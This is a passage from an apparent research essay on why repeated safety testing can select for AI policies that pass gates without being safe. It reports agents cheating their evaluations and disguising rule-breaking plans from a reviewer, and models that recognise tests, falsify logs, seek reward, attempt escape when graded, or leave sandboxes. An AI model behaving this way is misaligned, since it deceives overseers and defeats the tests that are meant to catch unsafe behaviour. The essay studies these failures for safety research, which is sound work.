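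Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, produced a similar error by following common practice. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 *holdout* examples, set aside for testing. Each example had 10,000 random attributes and a random label. They looked for attributes that seemed to predict the label in the training data, kept those that also seemed to predict it in the holdout, and built a classifier that took a vote of the best 500. It scored over 63% on the holdout, even though no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. The score was inflated because they had already used the holdout to choose the attributes.

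### A holdout that survives reuse

Dwork and colleagues' remedy, Thresholdout, puts a program between the developers and the holdout. The developers can use the training data freely, but they can query the holdout only through the program.

1. The developers submit a question with an average as its answer, such as how often a model is right.
2. The program works out the average on the training data and on the holdout.
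3. If the two are close (within 0.01, say, with some random noise added to this threshold), the program returns the training average. The developers learn only that the holdout roughly agrees.
4. If the two are further apart, the program returns the holdout average with noise added, and takes one unit from a fixed budget.
5. When the budget runs out, the program stops answering.

The method relies on *differential privacy*, a property first developed to protect personal data. Because of the noise, the answers would have been almost as likely if any one holdout example had been different. The developers therefore can't learn enough about individual examples to fit a model to them. In the experiment with random labels, Thresholdout kept the reported accuracy within 0.04 of the true accuracy, the threshold that Dwork and colleagues had set. When Dwork and colleagues made 20 of the attributes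 informative, the developers' procedure still found a good classifier.

The guarantee is that, with high probability, every answer lies within a chosen tolerance τ of the true average until the budget runs out. The number of questions can be exponential in the size of the holdout if few of them use any of the budget.

This does not carry over directly to an attacker's search. The proof assumes that the holdout is a random sample from the same source as the inputs in use. An attacker chooses inputs because this particular policy is weak on them, so an average over those inputs doesn't estimate anything about ordinary use. Measuring rare failures also requires a small tolerance τ, and the size of the holdout grows with 1/τ². Estimating a failure rate to within 1 in 10,000 therefore takes on the order of 100 million examples, while a clean test used only once can show that the rate is below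 1 in 10,000 with about 30,000. Finally, the method limits how much any single example affects the answer, but under a strict gate a single failure decides the outcome, so noise that hid the example would also hide the failure.

A second method from Dwork and colleagues, SparseValidate, is closer to a gate. It answers any yes-or-no question about the holdout, and its guarantee depends on how many different records of earlier answers the developers could have seen. If that number is at most L, the next policy they choose is at most L times as likely to wrongly pass the test as one chosen without seeing any answers. Suppose a gate with a fixed random test reports only "fail" until a policy passes. Before each attempt, the developers can have seen only one record, an unbroken run of failures. The chance that an unsafe policy gets through in ten attempts is therefore at most ten times the chance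 for a single attempt.

Reuse weakens a test more when the results are more detailed. If each "fail" came with the number of failed trials out of 200, nine failures could produce about 200⁹ different records, and the upper limit on the chance that an unsafe policy passes would be too high to be useful. Developers who patch a policy learn far more than that number, because they see the inputs that caused the failures. Even when they see only "fail", calculating the limit requires knowing the chance that one unsafe policy passes one test, and nobody knows that chance when the test is a search by an attacker.

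### Reused tests in ordinary machine learning

These are worst cases, and reused tests have held up much better in ordinary machine learning. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues collected new test images for CIFAR-10 and for ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs. Researchers had competed on the original test sets for almost ten years. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on the new CIFAR-10 images and 11 to 14 on the new ImageNet images.

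The latest models lost the least accuracy on the new tests. If models had become fitted to the old tests, the latest ones should have lost the most, because they came after the most tuning. Each percentage point gained on the old CIFAR-10 test went with about 1.7 points on the new one. The ImageNet figure was 1.1 points. The models also ranked in almost the same order on the old and new tests. Recht and colleagues think the new images were slightly harder, and they could recover the original ImageNet scores almost exactly by keeping only the easiest candidate images.

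Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues made a cleaner comparison in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*. The competition platform Kaggle splits each test set at random. Contestants see their score on one part throughout the competition, and the other part decides the winner. In 120 competitions, one of which drew 35,247 submissions, the two scores usually agreed closely. Among the top tenth of submissions, the scores differed by more than chance would explain, but typically by less than one percentage point. Most of the exceptions had an obvious cause. In one competition, the scores shown to contestants were based on only 90 examples, and another used about 4,000 recordings from just seven people.

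In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) deliberately broke the usual rule against using the test set to choose a model's settings. They trained 30 versions of a model with different settings, then compared the version that did best on a separate validation set with the one that did best on the test set. They repeated this 30 times for each of eight models on each of five tasks, training 36,000 models in total. Choosing by test score raised the average reported accuracy on CIFAR-10 by only 0.08 to 0.18 points, and in nearly half of the CIFAR-10 runs both methods chose the same version. On a language task with a much smaller test set, the gain was 1.0 to 1.6 points. The ranking of the eight models hardly changed on any task. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) likewise reports that about 60% of tuning runs showed no sign of this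 kind of overfitting.

The gap between theory and practice probably has several causes. Models trained on the same data tend to make the same mistakes, so a thousand submissions may contain only a few distinct ones. People also submit models to solve the task, and on Kaggle making real progress was apparently easier than exploiting the test. Fregonara and colleagues add that their search was a weak test of adaptive reuse, because it drew settings at random instead of using earlier scores to choose them. They also measured only one round of tuning, whereas many groups tune against a public benchmark over many rounds.

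### Whether this holds for rare failures

None of these studies could have detected an effect as small as those that matter for rare failures. Recht and colleagues' new test sets measure accuracy to within about one percentage point. An error of 0.1 percentage points is negligible on CIFAR-10, but it is ten times the permitted failure rate for a policy that is supposed to fail no more than once in 10,000 uses.

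Tests for rare failures also look more like Kaggle's exceptions than its typical competitions. A benchmark with 10,000 images may contain several hundred that a good classifier gets wrong, while a list of known catastrophic failures may have a few dozen entries. Many of those could be variations on one attack, much as the 4,000 recordings came from seven people. The reassuring result about rankings doesn't help much either. Benchmark users mainly want to know which model is better, so a benchmark can remain useful when every score is slightly too high. But a gate compares a policy with a fixed limit, so an inflated score can let an unsafe policy pass.

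The biggest difference is that Kaggle contestants see a score, while developers who patch a policy see the failing inputs and often train on them. As a check on their method, Fregonara and colleagues also trained models directly on the test data. Every model scored 100% on the image tasks and at least 98.9% on the language tasks, but these scores don't measure how well the models would do on new data. A patch that works only on the inputs the attacker found has the same effect on a smaller scale. The benchmark studies are therefore good evidence about redrawing, where developers see little more than a score, but poor evidence about patching.

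### Automated researchers as a measured loop

Anthropic's automated alignment researchers, AI agents that found remedies for ten kinds of misbehaviour, worked in a loop like this. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, recorded every attempt. For each kind of misbehaviour, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours on a small open model. Each time, an agent proposed a training method and wrote it up before seeing any result. A monitoring model then checked the code, the agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes, and a separate program scored it on three to five safety benchmarks. The agents never saw the test questions, but they knew the benchmarks' names and could read a shared leaderboard with every agent's scores and code.

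Each method was scored by how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result it closed. Scores were combined across the benchmarks so that a method had to improve on all of them to do well. The best methods closed from 26% of the gap (for sycophancy) to 96% (for reward hacking, which means exploiting a flawed measure of success). Chen and colleagues point out that these figures are somewhat too high because each is the best of roughly 150 noisy scores.

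Even so, the improvements carried over to the hidden benchmark, which the agents had not used, for all ten kinds of misbehaviour. They also appeared in almost every comparison in the automated audit, called Petri, in which an AI auditor invents new scenarios and tries to provoke the misbehaviour over several turns of conversation. The audit is the cleaner evidence for the chosen methods, because Chen and colleagues used the hidden benchmark to pick among the leading methods but did not use the audit to make any choice.

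Real improvement, then, can survive more than a hundred rounds against the same tests, but this seems to depend on using several different benchmarks. When a team of agents optimised a single test of prompt injection, its best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that test. On three others, the figures were −11.9%, 2.0% and 69.4%, so the improvement carried over to only one of them. Chen and colleagues also ran three teams that each optimised one benchmark for jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training). Every team improved its score on its own benchmark, but on benchmarks the teams had not used, the winners were on average no better than the untrained model.

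The main experiment also shows signs of wear. For two kinds of misbehaviour, Chen and colleagues audited methods from different points on the leaderboard, using Petri's scale from 1 to 10, where lower is safer. For deception, a method near the bottom scored 8.1, one near the middle 5.4 and the winner 5.7. For prompt injection, the figures were 7.8, 2.5 and 2.1. The winners therefore did little or no better in the audit than methods from the middle of the leaderboard. Leaderboard scores may have stopped measuring anything that Petri detects, or models this small may have reached the safest behaviour they are capable of. Only four methods were audited in each case, which is too few to tell which explanation is right.

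The loop also had a gate that rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities. With tests of 200 to 300 questions, the gate could detect only losses of more than about 11 to 13 percentage points. All ten winning methods made the model worse at following instructions, five of them by between 9.5 and 12 points. Safety training itself may cause losses of that size, but picking the safest method among those that pass would lead to the same result, because it ignores any loss too small for the gate to detect.

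### Cheating by the automated researchers

Chen and colleagues had a monitor read the full record of all 1,601 attempts. It confirmed cheating in 39 of them, or 2.4%, which they excluded. In 26 of the 39, the agent had resubmitted the same method in the hope of a luckier score. One agent reasoned that the process was "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model", which is an accurate description of the gate with 200 trials. In 10 cases, the agent built training data that copied a benchmark's format. In 8, it disguised a plan that broke the rules so that the reviewing model would approve it. (Some attempts did more than one of these.)

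Only the resubmissions worked. One reached the top three on its leaderboard, but none became the method Chen and colleagues reported. The 2.4% covers only what the monitor caught, and they say these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. It also leaves out leakage that breaks no rule. Almost every method came from an agent that had read the earlier scores and could build on whatever had raised them.

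Chen and colleagues say the approach can't yet handle rare failures, because the agents need a benchmark to optimise. An audit can replace the benchmark, but then it is no longer an independent check. In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and used the Petri audit as the score. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, it had closed 65% of the gap on Petri, compared with 72% for the released model. Because Petri guided this work, the 65% is weaker evidence than the Petri results in the main experiment.

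### A simulation of many generations

The same kind of selection can continue across generations of models when developers build new models from those that tested well. Eicher (2026) explored this in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, using a simulation borrowed from evolutionary biology. Each simulated model holds a set of "beliefs". A belief has a *signal*, which is its effect on the test score, and a *value*, which is the good or harm it does in use. Models with higher scores leave more copies in the next generation. Eicher calls a belief deceptive if it does harm but raises the score.

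In the version with a fixed test, the copies are exact and nothing new enters the population. The beliefs come from three clusters. Benign beliefs have high value and a high signal on average, and neutral ones are slightly positive on both. Deceptive beliefs are harmful but have the same average signal as benign ones, so the test can't distinguish between them. When deceptive beliefs made up 10% of the starting population, they made up about 32% of the final one.

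The 10% is the share of one cluster, while the 32% counts every belief with negative value and a positive signal, including many that must have come from the neutral cluster, so the true rise is smaller than it looks. Eicher's simplest version, which has a single cluster, allows a fairer comparison. If signal and value are unrelated, the share of deceptive beliefs rises from a quarter at the start to about 35% at the end. A rise makes sense because selection removes beliefs that lower the score, and half of those that raise it are harmful.

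Stronger selection made little difference to the outcome in the three-cluster version. Eicher attributes much of the change to drift, the random process in which some beliefs spread through a small population and others die out. So the simulation does not show that relying more on a test produces more deception.

It is also a model, not a measurement of any AI system. Eicher assumes that beliefs are separate items that act independently, that each model holds the same number of them, and that all evaluators judge alike. Eicher also chose the starting mixture, and the results depend heavily on it. For example, when half of the beliefs started in the deceptive cluster, the final share was 55%.

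More elaborate versions let beliefs change randomly and the test change over time. Replacing questions to target common deceptive beliefs did not help by itself and lowered the average value of the models. Making the signal a better guide to value reduced the deceptive share by 4.4 percentage points. Combining both measures with random changes to beliefs reduced it by 8.7 points and raised the average value. Eicher did not test the measures in pairs, so it is unclear whether all three are necessary.

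## Policies that behave well because they recognise a test

The models in Eicher's simulation behave the same way in a test as in use, but an evolving population can lose that property without anyone intending it. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment by Charles Ofria on digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves inside a computer with occasional random mutations. An organism that performs certain computing tasks runs its code faster and so replicates faster. To study how organisms withstand harmful mutations, Ofria had to stop them from getting faster.

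He therefore made the system pause whenever a mutation occurred, measure the mutant's replication rate in an isolated test environment, and delete the mutant if it replicated faster than its parent. Replication rates stayed flat for a while and then started to climb. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved to recognise those inputs and stop replicating, so they passed the test but replicated quickly outside it.

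Ofria then drew the test inputs from the same random distribution as the normal environment. This helped, but replication rates still rose, because organisms now performed the useful tasks only some of the time. An organism that did a task half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test. This second trick relied on luck rather than on recognising the test, and it worked because the gate tested each mutant once and then left it to multiply. Ofria solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each lineage and removing, in real time, any organism that would have out-replicated its ancestors.

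Nobody rewarded these organisms for deception, and they had no concept of a test. Some of them just happened to behave differently in the two settings, and the gate let those through.

### Detecting a test, acting on it and having something to hide

A policy that gets through a gate as Ofria's organisms first did can detect the test, behaves differently when it does, and has a harmful tendency that the test would otherwise have exposed. A policy can have some of these properties without the others. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) cites work by Nayan and colleagues in which recognising a test, acting on that recognition and controlling it varied independently. A language model may detect a test and answer exactly as it would have anyway. It may also be more careful in a test although its ordinary behaviour is acceptable, much as a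 good driver slows down a little in front of a police car. The test result then overstates how well the model ordinarily behaves, but it hides nothing dangerous.

Detection seems to come early and cheaply. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for it inside six open-weight models. They recorded each model's internal activity on 16 pairs of prompts, one member of each pair announcing a real user and the other an AI evaluator, and averaged the differences to get a direction that runs from "test" to "real use". They then checked where benchmark questions and real chat messages fell along it. At the best layer of every model, the direction ranked a benchmark question as more test-like than a chat message more than 70% of the time. (Benchmark questions also differ from chat messages in style, which may account for some of this.)

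For the two Olmo models, Heidari and colleagues could compare checkpoints from successive training stages. The distinction was already present in the base model, before any training as an assistant, and the first round of fine-tuning sharpened it. A testing loop can therefore draw on an existing ability to detect tests.

Developers usually measure test recognition, or *evaluation awareness*, by having a second model check the first model's written reasoning for remarks about tests. In the study by Heidari and colleagues, at least 93.9% of each model's responses contained no such remark, and how test-like a prompt looked in the model's internals hardly predicted whether the response would contain one.

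*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites the UK AI Security Institute's comparison of two versions of Claude Opus. When the institute asked the models after an interaction whether it had been a test, version 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time and version 4.5 only 12.5%. But version 4.6 raised the subject unprompted in 2.3% of cases, compared with 11.0% for version 4.5. The unprompted remarks alone would have suggested that recognition was falling. Asking afterwards is also an imperfect measure, because a model may not recognise a test until someone asks about it.

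Donnelly and colleagues examined whether tools that read internal activity could do better. They trained a version of Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign in its answer whenever it took a prompt for a test, and not to mention this in its reasoning. Each answer was therefore labelled by whether the model had taken the prompt for a test. They then tried to predict the sign using ten linear probes, 22 readouts that translate internal activity into words, and a set of models trained to answer questions about another model's activity. None of these consistently beat chance.

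The trained model also recognised some kinds of test much more reliably than others. Under a system prompt that made the labelling rule more salient, it marked as tests 99.7% of the questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, but only 5.0% of the harmful requests in HarmBench, a safety benchmark. Adding a statement to the system prompt that this was an evaluation raised the HarmBench figure to 94.3%. A model that is very good at recognising exam questions may still treat a safety test as an ordinary request, so a single figure for test recognition is hard to interpret without knowing which kind of test it came from.

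### How repeated testing favours recognition

In MacDermott's example, 100 of 1,000 policies are aligned, and 90% of the aligned policies and 10% of the misaligned ones pass a test. Suppose 20 of the 900 misaligned policies recognise such tests and behave well in them, so they pass as often as the aligned ones. Suppose also that the developers require a policy to pass several tests, which are otherwise independent.

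| Tests passed | Aligned | Misaligned, don't recognise the test | Misaligned, recognise the test | Chance that a policy left is aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 880 | 20 | 10.0% |
| 1 | 90 | 88 | 18 | 45.9% |
| 2 | 81 | 8.8 | 16.2 | 76.4% |
| 3 | 72.9 | 0.9 | 14.6 | 82.5% |

Without the 20 recognisers, a policy that passed three tests would have almost a 99% chance of being aligned. With them, the chance can't rise above 83% however many tests the developers add, because each test removes aligned policies and recognisers at the same rate. Recognisers make up about 2% of the misaligned policies at the start and 94% of those that pass all three tests.

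Here the tests only filter what the developers happen to produce. Training can also make policies that recognise tests more common. Redwood Research has proposed a *behavioural selection model*, in which training favours a pattern of thought to the extent that it leads to behaviour that gets the pattern selected. How easily training arrives at the pattern also matters.

The replicator equation, which biologists use for the spread of genes, makes this more exact. If a behaviour appears in a fraction π of a model's attempts and earns Δ more reward on average than the alternatives, then

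dπ/dt = r · π(1 − π) · Δ

where r is the speed of learning. A rare behaviour spreads slowly at first because π is small, and a behaviour with no advantage in reward doesn't spread. Recognition therefore gains little from a test that nearly every attempt passes. It gains most from one that the model usually fails unless it works out what the grader is looking for.

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives some reason to take such equations seriously. Its developers used how common behaviours were before reinforcement learning, and how much reward they earned, to predict how they would change during it. They also used a related equation for the reward itself, fitting its one learning constant on a single run. This equation predicted the gain in each component of the reward across 318 runs with a correlation of 0.79.

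A trait can also spread without earning anything, if it tends to occur alongside something that does. The Price equation, also from evolutionary biology, describes this case:

change in average trait = [Cov(w, z) + E(w · Δz)] / average w

Here z is the level of the trait, w is reproductive success (in training, how strongly the reward reinforces an attempt), and Δz is any change in the trait as it passes on. The covariance term is the selection. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained a model on school mathematics problems and followed individual features of its internal activity. The direction in which selection moved a feature was associated with whether that feature initially went with high or low reward, although the size and course of the change varied between features. Test recognition could hitchhike in this way if the attempts in which the model considers how someone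 will check the answer also happen to be more careful.

### Reasoning about oversight during the training of o3

In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (March 2026), a post on OpenAI's alignment research blog, Schoen and Nitishinskaya looked for something close to this in o3, one of OpenAI's reasoning models. They use "metagaming" to mean reasoning about rewards, grading or monitoring that lie outside the scenario's story, much as tabletop players metagame when they use knowledge from outside the game to choose a move. This is broader than test recognition. A model that obeys a rule because a monitor might notice a breach is metagaming even if it has no view on whether it is being tested.

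The study examined a stretch of reinforcement learning that aimed only at capabilities, contained no alignment tasks and came before any safety training. Over that stretch, the share of responses to alignment tests whose reasoning mentioned an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%. This share stayed at zero on capability tests, but metagaming in the broader sense rose on both kinds of test.

Metagaming probably rose because the model became readier to raise the subject of being tested. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the rise, since in a test called Log Falsification, metagaming increased steadily while the amount of reasoning stayed about the same. The model also didn't get significantly better at telling tests from real use when asked afterwards. Incentives also mattered. In one test, the model learned that scoring above a certain threshold would block its deployment, and it reasoned more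 and more about the evaluation over the course of training. This increase did not occur in a variant where scoring below the threshold would block deployment.

None of this improved the model's behaviour at the time. In another test, the model filled in a survey privately and then had to give a copy to a safety board, which would deny it upgrades if the answers looked too power-seeking. Reasoning about oversight became more common during training, but the rate of misaligned actions was about the same at the end as at the start.

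Between the end of this training and its release as o3, the model also went through safety training. Over that period, its rate of misaligned actions in Log Falsification fell from 95.2% to 0.7%, and its rate of visible metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. Log Falsification gives the model a goal, pushes it hard to pursue that goal, and then has it record readings that exceed a required limit. The model can avoid a penalty by falsifying the log. Schoen and Nitishinskaya say that the model may have learned to act well for good reasons, or may have learned to stop writing its metagaming down. They were still working on a way to tell which.

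If the motive changed, the 0.7% should carry over to situations where nobody is checking. If only the expression changed, it may not, and developers have also lost the written evidence that would have warned them. Safety training did not remove metagaming in other tests, which gives some reason for doubt. In a test with an impossible coding task, metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%. In the test where a high score would block deployment, it rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and misaligned actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8%.

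Schoen and Nitishinskaya point out that the testing loop may keep selecting for reasoning about whether the model is being monitored. Developers catch some misbehaviour in use, turn it into a test and work on the model until its score improves. If a model misbehaves only where it expects no monitoring, the cases they catch are the ones where it guessed wrong. The smallest change that would improve its score is to make it better at guessing when it is monitored.

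Visible metagaming is rare in everyday use. OpenAI's reviewers confirmed it in about 0.01% of sampled internal conversations with its coding tool and about 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT replies. None of the confirmed samples showed the model to be aware that it was in real use.

### What varied training selects for

A policy can pass by responding to what it believes the grader rewards, without recognising that it is being tested. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines *reward-seeking* as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on such beliefs. The grader may be a scoring program in training, a judge in a test or a monitor in deployment. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a competent reward-seeker produces the same outputs as an aligned model, so training has nothing to penalise.

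To separate the two, Højmark and colleagues changed what the model believed. They made two copies of the same model and fine-tuned each on invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and in the other set these preferences were reversed. They then gave both copies a task in which the model could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest. An aligned model would follow the leadership, and a reward-seeker would follow the grader. They put the beliefs in through training because a model might disbelieve such a statement in a prompt, or take it for a trap. (This does happen. When a prompt contrasted the grader's taste with the user's, GPT-5.5 treated the contrast as a test and wrote the code the user would like.)

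They applied this to checkpoints from the part of o3's training that aimed at capabilities.

| Checkpoint | Breaks the promise when the grader rewards finishing | Breaks the promise when the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The right-hand column is the worrying one for developers who use a test as a gate. In a test that plainly rewards honesty, the late checkpoint would look more honest than the early one, breaking its promise 9% of the time against 24%. But when it believes the grader wants results, it breaks its promise more than twice as often as the early one. A developer who ran only the honesty test would conclude that training had improved the model.

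The same trend appeared, with varying strength, across 14 coding tests in which the documents described harmless style preferences. During training, the model became more sensitive to the grader's preferences, while its choices between other authorities, such as users and developers, changed little. These checkpoints had no safety training, so the figures do not describe the o3 that people used. The effect may not generalise to other models. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after this kind of training, and did not find the effect.

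When a model learns the wrong lesson, developers often train it on more varied tasks so that narrow tricks stop working. This may strengthen reward-seeking instead. Suppose a model can succeed in each training environment either by a trick that works only there or by working out what the grader rewards, which works everywhere. Both succeed equally often, but the general strategy starts out 1,000 times rarer than any one trick. Each batch of training comes from a single environment and multiplies the weight of every strategy that works there by 1.01.

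After 1,000 batches from one environment, the trick and the general strategy have grown equally, so the trick is still 1,000 times more common. If the 1,000 batches come evenly from four environments, each trick grows for only 250 batches and the general strategy grows for all 1,000, which makes the general strategy about 1.7 times as common as each trick. If the same 1,000 batches come evenly from 100 environments, it becomes 19 times as common.

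*Physics of RL* uses a toy model of this kind to hypothesise that more diverse reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. In the model, enough diversity lets reward-seeking dominate by the end of training, however rare it is at the start. When initial rarity and diversity are plotted on logarithmic scales, the boundary between reward-seeking dominating and not dominating is roughly a straight line. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, sets out a general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, including reward-seeking.

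Van der Weij and colleagues have checked their framework on several training set-ups, but extending it to commercial models is still mostly theory. The o3 results show that reward-seeking rose as training went on, but not that varied training caused the rise. The toy models also assume that the general strategy does as well as the tricks do. Wanting to do what the user asked is a general strategy too, so varied training should also favour it. Whether it or reward-seeking wins would then depend on how common each was at the start and on how often the grader rewards something the user didn't want, since such errors favour reward-seeking.

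### Whether recognition changes behaviour

The evidence so far shows that models can detect tests and that training can make them attend to graders. To find out whether models behave better *because* they recognise a test, researchers have to change that recognition while keeping the rest of the test the same.

In 2025, Anthropic tested whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved well partly because it recognised tests. The model did much better than its predecessors on alignment tests, but it also remarked far more often that a scenario looked like a test. According to the model's system card, Anthropic's researchers identified internal activity associated with recognising artificial scenarios and suppressed it during the tests. Misaligned behaviour became more common in some of them, so part of the improvement seemed to depend on recognition. But the increase was moderate, and misbehaviour generally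 stayed at or below the level of earlier models. Redwood Research was more critical, arguing that the recognition made the alignment tests hard to trust and that Anthropic had probably caused it by training on scenarios that resembled them. If so, the revision loop selected for recognition in a commercial model.

Steering of this kind is imprecise. When Schoen and Nitishinskaya steered o3 and the late checkpoint from its capability training along a direction from "test" to "real use", behaviour improved on some tests and worsened on others. In some cases, steering in *either* direction removed the misaligned actions. They take this as a sign that o3 doesn't rely on the distinction between "test" and "real use". Experiments that steer in only one direction can also mislead, because a change in behaviour might come from the disturbance itself.

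A simpler experiment is to tell the model that it is being tested. *Value Leakage* (2026) measures how far language models' answers silently shift with the models' own values. When the researchers added a note saying that this was an evaluation, the bias shrank for almost every model. It almost vanished for Claude Opus 4.7 and reversed for Gemini 3.1 Pro. This is good evidence that models can adjust their behaviour to a test, but weaker evidence that they do so unprompted, because most of the models showed few clear signs of recognising the test without the note. The note may also work simply as a request to be careful.

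Some evidence goes against the idea that recognising a test drives behaviour. Donnelly and colleagues report that Knecht and colleagues (2026) inserted statements of test recognition into the reasoning of open-weight models, or removed them, and found at most small effects on the answers. Similar edits to o3's reasoning had earlier changed how often that model acted covertly. Both results may be right, since they come from different models and partly from different behaviours. Deleting a statement about a test also doesn't remove the model's internal recognition of it, which Heidari and colleagues found has little to do with what the model writes. The Knecht result is strong evidence that the written statements have little effect on behaviour in those models, so they are a poor warning sign and don't explain the behaviour well.

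*Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) describes another check, in a comparison of how models' reasoning treated cues about a preferred answer from the user and from a tool. Remarks about tests were more common with cues from the user, so recognising a test might have produced the difference in treatment. But such remarks stayed below 5% in every condition for 11 of the 15 models. Excluding the responses that contained them did not remove the difference, and for three models it grew slightly.

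Kaplan fine-tuned two small models on harmful advice and then asked them questions about self-interest, human oversight and harmful requests. Many of the questions looked like test questions, so a model that recognised them might have answered well despite the damage from the fine-tuning. However, answers to the questions that looked most like tests showed no less damage than answers to the others.

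Kaplan did find damage that an ordinary test would have missed, but for a different reason. One of the two models reasons before it answers. After fine-tuning on data that was up to three-quarters harmful, its answers were indistinguishable from those of a model trained only on correct advice. With reasoning switched off, its answers were worse the more harmful data it had been trained on. Its reasoning showed no sign of a bad plan behind a good answer, and even filling the reasoning phase with meaningless text seemed to hide about half as much of the damage as real reasoning did. So a model can pass in one setting and fail in another without recognising a test or having anything like an intention to conceal. This behaviour looks much like the conditional misalignment that fine-tuning can cause, with the reasoning setting as the trigger.

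Recognising a test can also make behaviour worse. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an experiment in which Qi and colleagues at Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Claude on the most flawed training tasks they could find, many of which rewarded cheating. The model cheated and hacked freely on graded tasks, but elsewhere it behaved no worse than the ordinary version. It helped with a terrorist plot or tried to escape onto the internet only when a prompt told it that it would be graded and a grader was plainly visible in its surroundings. A gate that avoided all signs of grading would have passed this model. That might have been the right verdict for ordinary conversation, but it would have been wrong for automated work in which a program scores the result.

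### A low failure rate in a model that suspects a test

Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026 and tested it in a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) that it had deliberately weakened. Help Net Security reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that the model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. But Mythos 5.2 also voiced suspicion that it was being tested more often than other recent Claude models did, and Anthropic says this makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict.

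Suppose Mythos 5.2 is no better than Mythos 5, so that it would still leave the sandbox in 39% of the scenarios it took to be real, but that it never does so when it suspects a test. For recognition alone to explain the overall rate of 3.1%, it would have to suspect a test in about 92% of the scenarios (1 − 0.031/0.39). That is a demanding condition, though perhaps not an impossible one. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reports that in 96% of cases a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Those were different tests, however, and a model can consider a possibility without acting on it.

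Claude Opus 5.5 is the better comparison. It left the sandbox in 3.3% of scenarios, almost the same rate, but voiced suspicion less often, so a low rate doesn't seem to require frequent stated suspicion. Opus 5.5 may still recognise tests without mentioning them, as Opus 4.6 apparently did. Heidari and colleagues mention a frontier model that remarked on tests so often that an outside evaluator declined to assess its alignment.

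Testers could also compare the runs in which a model voices suspicion with the runs in which it doesn't. If the failure rate is equally low in both, recognition of the test probably isn't what keeps it low. But when a model voices suspicion in 96% of runs, a tester would need about 750 runs to collect 30 without it. Those 30 wouldn't be a random sample, because a scenario that arouses no suspicion may also offer little temptation, and the model would then behave well whatever its disposition. More realistic tests would yield more runs without suspicion to compare.

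## Why a search over inputs can miss a conditional failure

More realistic tests help because their inputs are closer to those a policy receives in use. A short calculation shows how close they must be, and also that searching for dangerous inputs makes the test inputs less like those in use. Even a perfectly realistic test would miss some triggers, because nobody yet knows how to write them down.

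### How far a test result carries over to use

Suppose that test inputs come from a distribution P and inputs in deployment come from a distribution Q. The *total variation distance* between them, TV(P, Q), is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q assign to the same set of inputs. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap.

| Kind of request | Share of the test | Share of real use |
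|---|---|---|
| Coding | 50% | 45% |
| Writing | 40% | 30% |
| Web browsing | 10% | 25% |

Web browsing has the largest gap, 15 percentage points, so the distance is 0.15. (Coding and writing taken together have the same gap in the other direction.)

Now let F be the set of inputs on which the policy fails. Its failure rate is P(F) in the test and Q(F) in use. Since F is a set of inputs like any other, these two probabilities can't differ by more than the distance:

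Q(F) ≤ P(F) + TV(P, Q)

If the assistant fails on every browsing request and on nothing else, it fails 10% of the time in the test and 25% of the time in use. The difference equals the bound of 0.15, so tightening the bound requires knowing something about where the failures are.

To use the bound to show that a policy fails less than once in 10,000 uses, a developer would need a test without failures and a distance below 0.0001. Heidari and colleagues' finding that models' internal activity separates benchmark questions from chat messages suggests that the actual distance can be far larger. A ranking that is right 70% of the time requires a distance of at least 0.22, so even after a perfect score on those benchmarks, the bound would not rule out a 22% failure rate in chat.

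An attacker deliberately increases the distance between the distribution of tested inputs and that of ordinary inputs. Uesato and colleagues' attacker drew up to 10,000 ordinary starting conditions and ran the policy only on the one with the highest predicted risk. Suppose the inputs with the highest predicted risk make up a share s of all ordinary inputs. An ordinary input is in this group with probability s, while the top-scoring input out of N is in it with probability 1 − (1 − s)ᴺ. The distance is the largest difference between these two probabilities across all values of s.

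| Inputs drawn for each one tested | Distance from ordinary use |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.70 |
| 100 | 0.945 |
| 1,000 | 0.992 |
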